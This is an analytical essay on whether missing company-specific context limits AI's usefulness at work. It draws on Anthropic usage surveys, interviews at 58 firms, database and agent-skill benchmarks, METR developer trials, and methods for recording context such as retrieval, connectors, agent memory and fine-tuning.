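For its June edition, Anthropic (2026) surveyed users directly and linked about 9,700 responses to records of how those people used Claude. Respondents with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year did. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement, awareness of context and reasoning about particular situations. Experienced workers were especially likely to mention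 building trust and managing people. Anthropic suggests that these workers have built up tacit or context-specific expertise that AI can't easily imitate.

That may be right, but experienced people also do different work, such as management. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, compared with 7 percent of US employment. People may also overrate how hard they are to replace. The sample is far from representative in other ways too. About 30 percent of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, and only 12 percent were women.

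The survey also has a result that counts against context being a lasting barrier to AI. Experienced workers and beginners expected AI to make about the same progress in their own jobs over the next 12 months. If experienced workers thought their context would keep AI out, they should have expected slower progress than beginners did.

The June edition also compares Claude in a chat with Claude Code, an agent that can work in the user's own files. When people write a blog post or an article in a chat, the median conversation takes 13 rounds. In Claude Code, the median session has a single human prompt. Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and 0.26 points higher when both products ran on the same model, Sonnet. A product can therefore change how much people delegate even if the model stays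 the same. One plausible reason is that Claude Code can look things up without asking the user, though many of its users are programmers, who may already be more comfortable delegating.

As AI agents take over finding material, the amount of text a customer sends becomes a less reliable measure of how much context a task needs, because a one-line request may now lead an agent to search hundreds of files.

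### Interviews at 58 companies

The economists Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), all were business customers in the United States, and the researchers chose them for range, from AI startups and hedge funds to trucking companies and century-old firms. The sample is not representative, so its counts can't be generalized to the economy. It leaves out firms that never found a use for Claude, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, several of the stories are unflattering to Claude, which makes them easier to believe.

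The fullest set of those stories is in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). One chief technology officer called Claude a terrible product manager, because deciding which features matter depends on taste. Faisal says companies moved staff to code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions, which were bottlenecks that models could not handle.

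Sales judgement and strategy fit the context argument well, since they depend on particular clients and on choices the firm has yet to make. Code review fits less well because the context is usually on file. Somebody still has to read what the AI wrote and take responsibility for it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's staff, even in non-technical jobs, would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce.

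A project manager at a construction company used to phone every building site each morning, ask about progress and write a daily report for the client. An AI agent can now do this, which leaves the manager time to talk to clients about more important problems. The state of a site at eight in the morning is proprietary context that no archive contains, but the task could be automated because the manager already knew whom to ask and what to ask them every day. Context that somebody can state in a sentence does little to protect a job if the questions are the same each morning. The conversations with clients are harder to automate because the manager doesn't know beforehand what will come up.

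The AI uses that interviewees rated most highly often came with larger changes to how the company organized work. Some firms combined finding new customers, selling to large accounts and looking after existing clients in a single job, which reduces how often employees have to explain a client to each other. Others built shared data warehouses so that sales and operations staff could query business data with AI. Both changes make context easier to get, but the people who made them also gave the ratings, and a company that reorganizes well may do other things well too.

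### Experts who would not help

Companies that tried to automate expert work from the top down often needed help from the experts whose work the system would take over, because they were usually the best people to write the instructions, design the workflow and judge the results. One employee compared cooperating to building their own coffin. Workers also worried about surveillance, and some supervisors did start the day with an AI-generated report on each person's workload and error rate, which let them ask at once why someone had slowed down.

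In the clearest case of a failure unrelated to context, a company introduced an AI document-review tool that it hoped would double its reviewers' productivity and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90 percent. Some reviewers could soon finish a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. According to 虎嗅网, even where the tool was capable enough, managers had trouble persuading staff to take on twice the workload, and they considered offering gift cards. The reviewers had little to gain from going faster, so better records would not have helped. Of the uses for which interviewees described a benefit, 55 percent increased the company's output and 19 percent cut its costs, but only 7 percent directly benefited employees.

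### Hiring, layoffs and contractors

Two-thirds of the companies reported hiring less because of AI. Some didn't replace people who left, and more found they could grow without hiring as fast as before. A smaller number reported hiring more. Six startups estimated that they would need four times as many people, on average, to do the same work without AI. Layoffs were rare. Two companies had eliminated positions through automation, and another five had dismissed people who firmly resisted using AI.

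Contractors fared worse. Nine companies cut outside contracts for work such as software development, customer service and legal services, and one financial firm dropped more than 100 offshore data and development contractors. This roughly fits the context argument. A firm that sends work overseas has to explain it, usually in writing, to people who don't know the business, and that brief gives an AI system much of the context it needs. But contractors are also easier to drop than employees, because a firm can let their contracts run out. An executive whose company had dismissed its overseas design agency said it did so because AI was faster, better and cheaper.

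### Which obstacles would more context remove?

A rough way to separate missing context from other obstacles is to ask whether the problem would remain if the AI system had every fact and document that the firm's people have. This test gives mixed results on cases from the interviews.

| Case | What went wrong | Would full context have solved it? |
|---|---|---|
| A financial forecast | The AI relied on outdated assumptions | Yes, if the current ones existed |
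| Choosing product features | The AI chose badly | Partly, since some of it is taste |
| Automating an expert's work | The expert saw no reason to help | Yes, but the expert has it |
| Document review | Reviewers didn't want twice the work | No |
| A product interface in ten languages | The firm had no support staff who spoke them | No |
| A home-made recruiting dashboard | Upkeep made a $30–100 monthly subscription the better deal | No |

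In the last two cases, the obstacle was the follow-up work, not what the AI knew. At the equipment maker, Claude could easily translate the interface, but customers who bought the product in a new language would also have expected help in that language. The law firm's operations director gave up on the dashboard because someone would have had to maintain it, and it didn't make sense to give that job to a recruiting manager.

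Evidence from outside Anthropic also tends to point to obstacles other than missing context. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports on a private dinner of human-resources executives and on interviews with consultants. One executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill without a clear account of what the money had bought. Others thought that companies would have to redesign entire workflows before individual gains showed up in results. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners described banks holding back because they might be liable if an agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. Knowing more about the customer would make that mistake less common, but it wouldn't settle who pays when it happens.

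These are anecdotes, and consultants who sell reorganizations have a reason to say that companies need them. Anthropic has less to gain from admitting that customers are slow to change, but Peck notes that its filing to go public lists "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to growth. Lack of practice is another obstacle. Executives quoted in The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents* expect that white-collar workers, especially those who aren't software engineers, will need time to learn how to use the latest tools well.

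Financial results can't show whether missing context limits what companies gain from AI. Peck cites data from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, showing that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Missing context could explain that, but so could liability fears, poor training or a badly designed workflow.

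Official figures on adoption are more representative but include little about causes. In a US Census Bureau survey that Appel and colleagues cite, 9.7 percent of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in early August 2025, up from 3.7 percent in the autumn of 2023. About one in four firms in the information sector used it, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants. Missing context can't be the main reason for that gap, because a language model can't do physical work such as carrying plates, even if a restaurant chain has all its routines in a manual.

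Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, a survey of businesses, is more suggestive. It found that 57 percent used agents for work with several stages, but only 16 percent used them for processes that run across teams or from end to end. Context scattered among departments could explain the gap, because no single team could tell the agent everything it needed. But the gap could also arise because a process that crosses departments needs access rights from each of them, an agreed budget and someone to take responsibility if it fails.

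Surveys that ask companies to name their obstacles would not easily separate these causes, because one can produce another and two people can give different but correct accounts of the same problem. If an expert declines to explain how the firm prices its largest accounts, the manager in charge of the project will probably report resistance to change, and the engineer building the agent will report missing data.

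## How much does output quality depend on supplied context and on who uses the AI?

Controlled tests can separate missing context from other obstacles better than surveys and interviews. Researchers give a model the same task with and without a piece of context, or give the same AI to people who know different things, and compare the results. Most of these tests vary the context, and many use databases, where the number a query returns is either right or wrong.

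### One database query, step by step

DABStep is a test that the payments company Adyen and the AI platform Hugging Face built around 138,236 card transactions and a table of fee rules. One question is what fee, on average, the card network NexPay would charge for a credit transaction of 50 euros. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, traced how a model gets it wrong:

1. The model looks at the fee table and finds a column named `is_credit`. Some rules have a value there, and others have an empty cell.
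2. It writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The query keeps only the NexPay rules where `is_credit = true`, works out each rule's fee on 50 euros and averages the results.
3. The database drops every rule whose cell is empty. SQL treats an empty cell (NULL) as an unknown value, and an unknown value doesn't count as true.
4. In this table, however, an empty cell means that the rule applies to every transaction, including credit. The query has just thrown away rules that belong in the average.
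5. The model reports 0.353053. The right answer is 0.352294, which it would have found by keeping the rules where the cell is either true or empty.

The error here happens to be only about 0.2 percent, but it could be much larger. If one rule charged 0.40 for credit transactions only, and another charged 0.10 and had an empty cell, the right average would be 0.25 but the query would return 0.40. In either case the query runs without crashing and returns a number that looks reasonable.

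The query is good SQL, and a skilled analyst from a competitor might well write the same one on the first day. That analyst would have knowledge of the field, such as SQL and how card fees work, but would lack the knowledge of the firm needed to tell what an empty cell means in this table. The meaning can't be worked out from the column names, but the manual that comes with the data explains it in one sentence.

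### Having the manual and using it

Ye tested four models on the DABStep questions under four conditions. In the first, the models saw only the tables and their column names. In the second, the prompt also included the whole manual, about 22,000 characters. In the third, the models had tools for looking up definitions that Ye had prepared from the manual, one at a time. The fourth was a control, with the same tools but with the definitions blanked out by a script. The table shows the percentage of hard questions each model answered correctly.

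| | GLM-5.3-flash | DeepSeek-v4-flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables only | 13.9 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 37.0 |
| Lookup tools, definitions blanked out | 19.3 | 22.6 | 38.0 | 51.2 |
| Manual pasted into the prompt | 22.9 | 42.9 | 23.8 | 50.3 |
| Lookup tools with definitions | 55.1 | 56.6 | 68.4 | 77.4 |

The definitions and tools together added 34 to 46 points. In the control, the tools alone accounted for little or none of this gain on the two cheaper models and about a third of it on the two stronger ones.

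Pasting in the manual helped much less, and barely helped Claude Sonnet 5. The manual states the rule about empty cells, yet on the NexPay question the model gave the same wrong answer with the manual as without it. Ye also examined the queries for 97 questions that each depend on six of the fee conventions. GPT-5.6 included all six in 98 percent of its queries when it could look them up, but in only 4 percent when the manual was in its prompt.

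The definitions also included information missing from the manual. Some columns use an empty list where the manual refers to an empty cell. Ye worked this out from the data and added it to the definitions. Reversing that one clause changes the answer to 87 of the 97 questions. Part of the gain therefore comes from Ye's work investigating the data and settling what the manual left open, which is part of the effort of supplying context but isn't measured by a page count.

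The benefit of the definitions was also narrow. They cover fees, the subject of 294 of the 332 hard questions. On the other 38, they gave no detectable advantage over the pasted manual. On easy questions, the pasted manual did best with every model.

Even with the definitions, the models got many fee questions wrong. Ye turned the definitions into two database views, which correctly answered all 176 questions they covered. GPT-5.6 got 95 percent of those questions right by writing its own queries. But it got only 56 percent right on 148 others, which use the same conventions and add a hypothetical scenario or a search for the best option. It fell short there on reasoning, which more documentation would probably not have fixed.

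### Tests on private company data

Anyone can download DABStep's manual, so the test only imitates proprietary context. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) uses real private data warehouses from an academic institution, a research laboratory and a residential facility. It includes 254 queries collected from logs and reports, and almost 8,900 more that the researchers composed from the same patterns and experts checked.

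In the latest version of the test, an agent built for database work and running on GPT-5.2 answered 10.8 percent of the questions without hints and 30.1 percent when Chen and colleagues supplied them. The gain can't be attributed to business knowledge alone, because the hints also list the right tables and columns, explain how to connect them and break the question into parts. Averaged over seven models, this agent went from 9.5 percent to 18.9 percent with the hints about tables, columns and connections, and to 25.9 percent when business facts and the breakdown of the question were added.

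Complexity was a larger obstacle than the need for private facts. The agent answered 32 percent of simple questions that needed such a fact, but only 7 percent of complicated questions that needed none. Some of the private facts were also available to the model if it knew where to look. For example, one question mentions the "Stata building", which the rooms table lists only as building 32, so the model has to find the name in another table. Other conventions are harder to spot. When a question called for privately owned academic buildings, models sometimes left out both conditions and returned every building, even with hints.

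These scores come from 2025 models and are best treated as historical. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of models from early 2026, using 1,066 business questions about finance, treasury, personnel and similar subjects. Of these questions, 96 percent depend on private rules, such as how a company defines a measure of profit. The best system, Claude Code, could run a query, look at the result and try again. It scored 6.8 percent with only the question and table layouts, 15.9 percent with a background document, and 21.4 percent with short notes in which experts had picked out the relevant rules.

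The documents are only a few thousand words long, so the difficulty didn't come from searching a huge archive. Liao and colleagues also gave 212 of the questions to human experts, who answered 33.5 percent correctly without help, 46.2 percent with the document and 84.0 percent with the notes. On the same questions, Claude Code's score rose from 6.1 to 20.3 percent with the notes.

Experts who lacked the private rules also got the answer wrong two-thirds of the time, as new employees would. With the rules, the experts could do most of the work, but the agent still failed four times out of five. On these questions, missing context held people back more than it did the AI, because the AI also had trouble writing the long queries.

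An older test called BIRD, which uses public databases and comes with a human-written hint for each question, gave a different result. *Before Generation, Align it!* (2024) reports that the hints raised GPT-4's score from 34.9 to 54.9 percent. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023), the paper that introduced BIRD, also tested people, using a score that rewards fast queries as well as correct ones. On that score, the hints raised people from 70.4 to 90.3 and GPT-4 from 40.2 to 60.8. Both gained about 20 points, perhaps because BIRD's queries are much shorter and the model could usually use the hint it was given.

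### Did a person have to write the context?

In most of these tests, a person wrote or checked the notes. If a model could write them equally well, supplying context would take much less human work. The most direct comparison is *SkillsBench*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026). It tests "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts and templates, that an agent can open while it works. Li and colleagues ran each of 87 tasks in eight fields three times with human-curated skills and three times without them, on 18 combinations of model and agent software.

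The curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every combination improved, by 4 to 26 points. Natural science tasks gained the most, rising from 42.0 to 70.8 percent. Office work rose from 40.5 to 53.0 percent, finance and economics from 19.1 to 33.3, and software engineering from 37.6 to 49.2. These averages probably overstate the usual benefit, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

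For three of the combinations they added another condition, in which the model first wrote its own skills and then a fresh session of the same model used them. Success rates fell below those for no skills at all:

| | No skills | Model-written | Human-curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

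Much of the damage came from the procedure, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that a person has to write the guidance. Li and colleagues inspected 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened the skills. In one Claude Code run, the agent spent the whole attempt writing guidance and never finished the task. Some guidance was also wrong. For a task about a 3D scan, the model wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and built in a conversion, so the answer was off by a factor of a thousand. The human-written version warned against that assumption, although Li and colleagues later changed the scoring to accept the millimetre reading too.

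*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, reports a smaller drop in an earlier version of the test, where agents with model-written skills scored an average of 1.3 points lower than agents with no skills. The tasks and models have changed since, so the larger drop in the later version doesn't show that models are getting worse at writing skills.

Another, simpler reason to expect little from this condition is that a model writing its own instructions from only the task and its training adds no new facts. It can organize the information it has, but it can't determine what an empty cell means to a payments company if nothing in the task indicates it.

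Models do better when they can find the relevant facts. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) cites work in which automatically generated notes produced higher accuracy on BIRD than human-written notes. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) describes a system that condenses a company's past queries into short reference cards. On 300 BEAVER questions, the cards did about as well as the original queries, and using both did best, though the sample was too small to be sure of either result. People had written the original queries, and each query recorded a little of what its writer knew. A model might learn the rule about empty cells from a few hundred old queries that handle them correctly. So a person may not need to write the notes, but someone usually has to have recorded the fact where a model can find it.

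Agents also have trouble choosing which skills to use. In *SkillsBench*, the relevant skills are already in the agent's folder. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 of the same tasks under more realistic conditions, including a search through a collection of 34,000 skills. Performance dropped substantially as agents had to choose more for themselves. The length of the instructions also mattered. Li and colleagues found gains of 19 to 22 points from short and medium-length instructions but less than one point from the most exhaustive, though only five tasks had instructions that long.

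*SkillsBench* is better evidence about expertise than about proprietary context. Its contributors took the skills from public repositories or their own experience, and the rules require each skill to apply to a class of problems. A guide to processing laboratory data, for example, is useful in any laboratory. A firm could write down its own conventions in the same format, but the test doesn't measure how much that would help.

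### Instruction files that made little difference

Programmers have added a file of context for AI coding agents to more than 60,000 public code repositories. The file, usually named AGENTS.md, describes how the project works. In the best tests so far, these files hardly help, although the results with databases suggest they should help a great deal.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known open-source projects. Context files written by the developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. Model-written files lowered it by 2 points, which could also be chance. The difference between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so the developers' files did seem to work better than the model-written ones. Model-written files raised the cost of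 running the agents by more than 20 percent, and developers' files raised it by up to 19 percent.

The agents did pay attention to the files. They used a particular package-management tool 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But many files mostly described how the code is organized, and agents found the relevant code just as quickly without them. A list of folders leaves out the designers' reasons, which Shaw considers much more important than the structure itself.

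The design of the test also made the files less useful. Many of the original requests were too vague for a fair test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite each one as a detailed specification, drawing on the real solution without giving it away. These specifications supplied much of the context that a developer would normally have to find out, such as what the new feature should do in an awkward case. The result shows that a general file adds little to a precise request, but the test did not measure how much it adds to a vague one, and office requests are often vague.

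Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, used more recent models and the projects' own descriptions of each change. Across 288 runs on 17 tasks, Claude Code succeeded 53 percent of the time without a context file and 56 percent with one, while OpenAI's Codex went from 59 to 57 percent. In the attempts that nearly worked, Khatri found that the agents had lacked skill more than information. One agent, for example, was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure. But the sample was small, and Khatri estimates that the test would have detected even a 30-point improvement only 57 percent of the time.

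The file did save time in one project, where it included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about 24 percent sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, but it is to be expected, because an agent could otherwise learn how long the tests take only by running them.

Open-source code may be a poor guide to company code. Bakal (2026) points out in *Knowledge Activation* that models have learned the conventions of open-source software from huge amounts of training data, but have not been trained on a company's deployment procedures and compliance rules. Bakal works at Yahoo, which gave its engineers a library of 87 skills containing such knowledge. In a survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. The argument is reasonable, but the survey supports it only weakly because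 people are bad at estimating how much time AI saves them.

### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

A model that already gets most answers right can't gain many points, so raw gains are hard to compare. Li and colleagues also calculate what share of the original failures the added context removes:

share of failures removed = (score with context − score without) / (100 − score without)

If a model goes from 40 to 70 percent, it had 60 points left to gain and gained 30, so the share is one half. Applied to the tests above, the formula gives:

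| Test | Who did the work | Without | With | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before Generation, Align it!* | GPT-4 | 34.9 | 54.9 | 31% |
| Liao and colleagues, expert notes | Claude Code | 6.1 | 20.3 | 15% |
| Liao and colleagues, expert notes | Human experts | 33.5 | 84.0 | 76% |
| Li and colleagues, curated skills | Average of 18 combinations | 33.9 | 50.5 | 25% |
| Ye, lookup tools and definitions | GLM-5.3-flash | 13.9 | 55.1 | 48% |
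| Ye, lookup tools and definitions | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 22.6 | 56.6 | 44% |
| Ye, lookup tools and definitions | Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9 | 68.4 | 59% |
| Ye, lookup tools and definitions | GPT-5.6 | 37.0 | 77.4 | 64% |

Comparisons between different tests mean little because the questions and the kinds of help differ. Within Ye's test, the gain in points is roughly the same from the weakest model to the strongest, and the share of failures removed tends to rise with model strength. Across the 18 combinations in *SkillsBench*, the score without skills barely correlates with the number of points gained. Neither result suggests that better models need context less.

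Stronger models seem to be better both at guessing a convention from the data and at using it once they have it. On the 176 questions that Ye's definitions fully cover, GPT-5.6 got 32 percent right from the tables alone, while the other three models got between 3 and 9 percent. With the definitions, GPT-5.6 got 95 percent right and GLM-5.3-flash got 61 percent. So far the two effects have roughly cancelled out, and supplying the definitions has helped stronger and weaker models by about the same amount.

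That balance may not last. A model that already uses nearly everything in the notes it receives can't get much more out of them, but it can still get better at answering without them, so the benefit of supplying notes should eventually shrink on questions like these. How much it shrinks depends on what the notes contain. A good model might guess that an empty cell means "everything", because database designers fairly often use it that way, but nobody could guess a discount that a salesperson promised over the phone. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which probably guess better than GPT-5.6 does.

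Accuracy on simpler questions is already close to the maximum. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* reports a test on well-organized data in which adding a set of formal business definitions raised accuracy from 90.0 to 98.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 84.1 to 100 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. These gains are small, but reducing errors from one figure in ten to one in fifty could determine whether a finance department has to check every figure.

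The definitions also changed how models failed. Models that failed with the definitions typically replied that they couldn't answer, while those that failed without them typically gave a wrong number with confidence. After a refusal, someone at the firm has to ask a colleague, but a wrong number may go into a report.

### The same AI in different hands

If context matters, results should also depend on who is using the AI. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether AI lets people do the work of another occupation as well as specialists in it. In their experiment, 78 employees of IG Group, a British financial technology company, had to work out the concept for an article and then write it.

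Web analysts were the specialists in writing articles, marketing staff did related work, and technology staff did something quite different. Fortune (2026) reports that AI could close the gaps between these groups when they worked out the concept for an article. When it came to writing, marketing staff with AI produced articles about as good as the web analysts', but technology staff with the same tools still did worse. Vendraminelli told Harvard Business Review that "AI can only take people so far".

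The experiment predates the current models, and its 78 participants were split across three occupations, so the groups were small. A newer model might well write an article that nobody needs to improve, in which case the technology staff would catch up. A more basic limitation for the argument about proprietary context is that all the participants worked for IG. The technology staff knew the company too, but they lacked practice in this kind of writing, which web analysts at any firm would have. The wall that Vendraminelli and colleagues found is therefore mostly a lack of expertise. The result suggests that experienced professionals get more out of AI than novices do, but it provides little evidence about whether those professionals need years at the same firm.

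METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied software developers who knew their projects well. According to the summary reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in early 2025 on open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to speed them up, but they took about 20 percent longer when they were allowed to use it.

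One explanation for the slowdown is that the developers knew things about their projects that the AI didn't, and lost time explaining them or fixing work that didn't account for them. This fits the context argument well, but the trial can't confirm it, because METR randomized tasks rather than developers, and all the developers knew their projects well. Without equally skilled developers who were new to the code, we can't tell how much of the slowdown came from inside knowledge and how much from the mediocre tools of the time.

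The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) started a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Developers from the first trial needed an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included a slowdown. Many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true gains were probably larger, and METR considers the data unreliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save substantial time.

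AI, then, probably now speeds up people who know their projects very well. Any private knowledge the AI lacked in early 2025 was not a lasting obstacle to assistance, since the developer can supply it. It is harder to say whether a firm could do without the developer. Neither METR's trials nor the IG experiment can settle this, because neither compared people in the same occupation who differed in how well they knew the firm.

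A better test would compare IG's web analysts with equally experienced web analysts from a rival, all using the same AI, then repeat the comparison after the outsiders had read a good briefing. If the briefing closed the gap between the groups, the insiders' advantage would be worth only what the briefing cost to write. Any remaining gap would be a first measure of the knowledge that insiders use and can't easily pass on.

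## Can companies record the context and give it to AI systems?

Companies can already give AI systems much of what they have on file. Capturing what staff know but have never written down is harder. The clearest success so far is in customer support, where one firm had transcripts of a huge number of conversations. Firms can choose from seven main methods.

| Method | Context it reaches | Main cost | Upkeep | Typical failure |
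|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over company files | Recorded and accessible | Sorting files, setting permissions | Removing old versions | Finds an outdated document that matches the question |
| Connectors to business software | Recorded, including today's entries | Access rights and security | Following changes in each program | The program's owner cuts off access |
| Written instructions | Unrecorded but easy to state | Time of someone who knows the procedure | A revision whenever the procedure changes | Two rules conflict, or one no longer holds |
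| Interviews with experts | Unrecorded but easy to state, and a little that is tacit | The experts' hours | Repeat interviews | The expert leaves out what seems obvious |
| Agent memory | Whatever comes up while people work with AI | Little staff time | Deciding which notes have expired | Old notes contradict new ones |
| Recordings of people at work | Some tacit knowledge | Removing private and client material | New recordings as the work changes | Shows what people did but not why |
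| Further training on company records | Tacit, given enough examples | Examples, computing and testing | Retraining | Copies bad habits, and can't easily unlearn a forbidden fact |

None of these methods can supply context that doesn't exist yet, although a connector can deliver a decision minutes after somebody records it. Every method requires permission to use restricted material.

### Finding what is already on file

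Search tools usually cut documents into passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The tool converts a question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and gives them to the model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

Searching by similarity can return the wrong passage. Suppose an account executive asks what discount a client gets. The original contract, a later amendment and a draft that the client rejected will all match the question closely, and their similarity scores don't show which one is in force. Bakal criticizes the method for this reason. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026), a design for sharing knowledge between colleagues' AI agents, cites research on departments that work apart and invent different names for the same thing. A query that uses one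 department's term can then miss an answer filed under another's. An agent that searches several times and compares dates will avoid some of these mistakes, but it can't tell that the client rejected the draft if the rejection came by phone.

A connector links an AI agent to another program, such as the customer database or a calendar, so that the agent can retrieve the current record instead of searching an old copy. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. Bakal objects that an agent learns from a connector which tools exist and how to use them, but not when the company wants them used. For example, an agent might be able to issue a refund without knowing that refunds to the largest clients go through the account executive.

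Connectors also depend on the owner of the other program, who can decide which AI systems read a firm's messages. Slack, the workplace messaging service, at one point blocked other software firms from searching or storing messages even where customers had agreed to it, as McLaughlin and Palazzolo report in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data*. OpenAI had to negotiate with Slack over letting customers and its own staff reach their Slack messages from ChatGPT, according to Palazzolo's *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*.

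### Getting people to write it down or explain it

Written instructions are the most direct way to give an AI system a fact that somebody can state in a sentence. Bakal proposes a standard format for these instructions with seven parts, including the purpose, the steps, the tools, the limits on what the agent may do, and scripts that check the result. The scripts seem the most useful addition because they can reject a wrong result even when the agent has misread the instructions.

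Without such files, senior engineers have to correct agents each time they break a company convention. Writing the conventions down replaces many interruptions with one longer job, but somebody then has to keep the file up to date. Developers of coding projects seem to do this, since a study of 2,303 instruction files, cited by Bakal, found that they revise the files much as they revise configuration code. Only 14.5 percent of the files specified rules on governance or security, however, so an agent could often learn how to do something without learning that it wasn't allowed to. Such files have also had mixed results in tests of coding agents.

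Interviews can uncover facts that nobody thought to write down. The interviewer goes through past cases with an expert, asks why each one turned out as it did, drafts a rule and tries it on new cases. Builders of expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s, relied on this method and found it a serious bottleneck. It took up the time of the most valuable staff, and people often described how they were supposed to work rather than how they actually worked. Questions about a particular decision ("Why did you refuse this discount in March?") tend to work better than requests for a general rule.

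Showing the expert a bad answer may work better still. At NotCo, the food company whose AI system proposed a green milk, Chatterji and colleagues argue that the failure brought out part of what the chefs knew by making them state an expectation they had always taken for granted. An AI system can produce wrong drafts for an expert to correct at almost no cost, which makes this form of interview much cheaper than in the 1980s. But the expert's time still costs the same, and the drafts have to contain errors that prompt the expert to state what is missing. If the agent never proposes quarterly billing, the executive may never mention that this client hates it.

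Some AI and software companies send engineers to work with a client for weeks or months. Palantir popularized this practice as "forward-deployed engineering", and AI developers including OpenAI have since adopted it. The engineer watches the work, asks about exceptions and changes the system on the spot, which helps when the people who build agents would otherwise never see a department's informal rules. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year (an invented but plausible figure), three months cost $75,000, nearly four times the yearly context cost in the earlier account-renewal example. That expense makes sense for a large client with many tasks to automate, but not for four renewals.

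### Collecting context while people work

Agent memory takes much less effort than interviews because it saves notes as people work. If an engineer and an AI assistant reject a design because it failed last year, the software can record the decision and the reason, then retrieve them when the question comes up again.

Sundaresan wants colleagues' agents to share such notes. In the paper's example, Alice is connecting a login system, and her assistant queries Bob's, which finds the reasoning Bob recorded when he solved the same problem three months earlier. Alice gets the answer, credited to Bob, without anyone interrupting him. Each person's notes stay in their own store, and a central server only routes the questions. One drawback is that Bob's notes are unavailable while his computer is off.

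Earlier attempts to share knowledge this way often used directories of who knew what, and people stopped updating them when they got busy. Automatic notes solve that problem, but somebody still has to notice that Bob's solution stopped working last month. The notes also cover only part of what Bob knows. Sundaresan calls them "residues" of tacit knowledge and concedes that they can't capture physical skill or knowledge that an organization holds collectively.

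Recordings of calls, screens and keystrokes can cover more of the working day, and some companies, including Meta, have recorded their own staff's computer use to train AI. Recording is cheap, but preparing the recordings is expensive because they also pick up passwords, private messages and information about clients. Recordings also leave out people's reasons. For example, a screen recording might show an executive typing a price, pausing for a minute and lowering it by 8 percent. A model might work out the executive's reasoning from thousands of similar pauses and a record of which deals closed, but it can't do so from one pause.

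### A support tool that learned from the best agents

Further training means taking an existing model and training it on a firm's own records. Chatterji and colleagues distinguish between training on documents, which carries over what people have written down, and training on people's choices, ratings and corrections, which can carry over part of their tacit knowledge. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) provides the best evidence that the second kind works.

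"Generative AI at Work" studied a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small American firms. Its human support agents, mostly in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat. The average session lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong. Good agents asked more questions before they offered a solution.

An outside AI company built an assistant in the following way:

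1. It took OpenAI's GPT-3 model and trained it further on a large set of the firm's support conversations.
2. Each conversation had labels for its outcome, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took.
3. Conversations by top performers counted for more in the training.
4. A further round of training favoured replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents, and discouraged unprofessional language.
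5. During a live chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the firm's internal documents. The agent could use, edit or ignore them. On topics with too little training data, it suggested nothing.

The model could learn the habits that made the best agents good, such as when they asked a question or how they calmed an angry customer. Nobody had to describe these habits because the text already contained them, along with the results.

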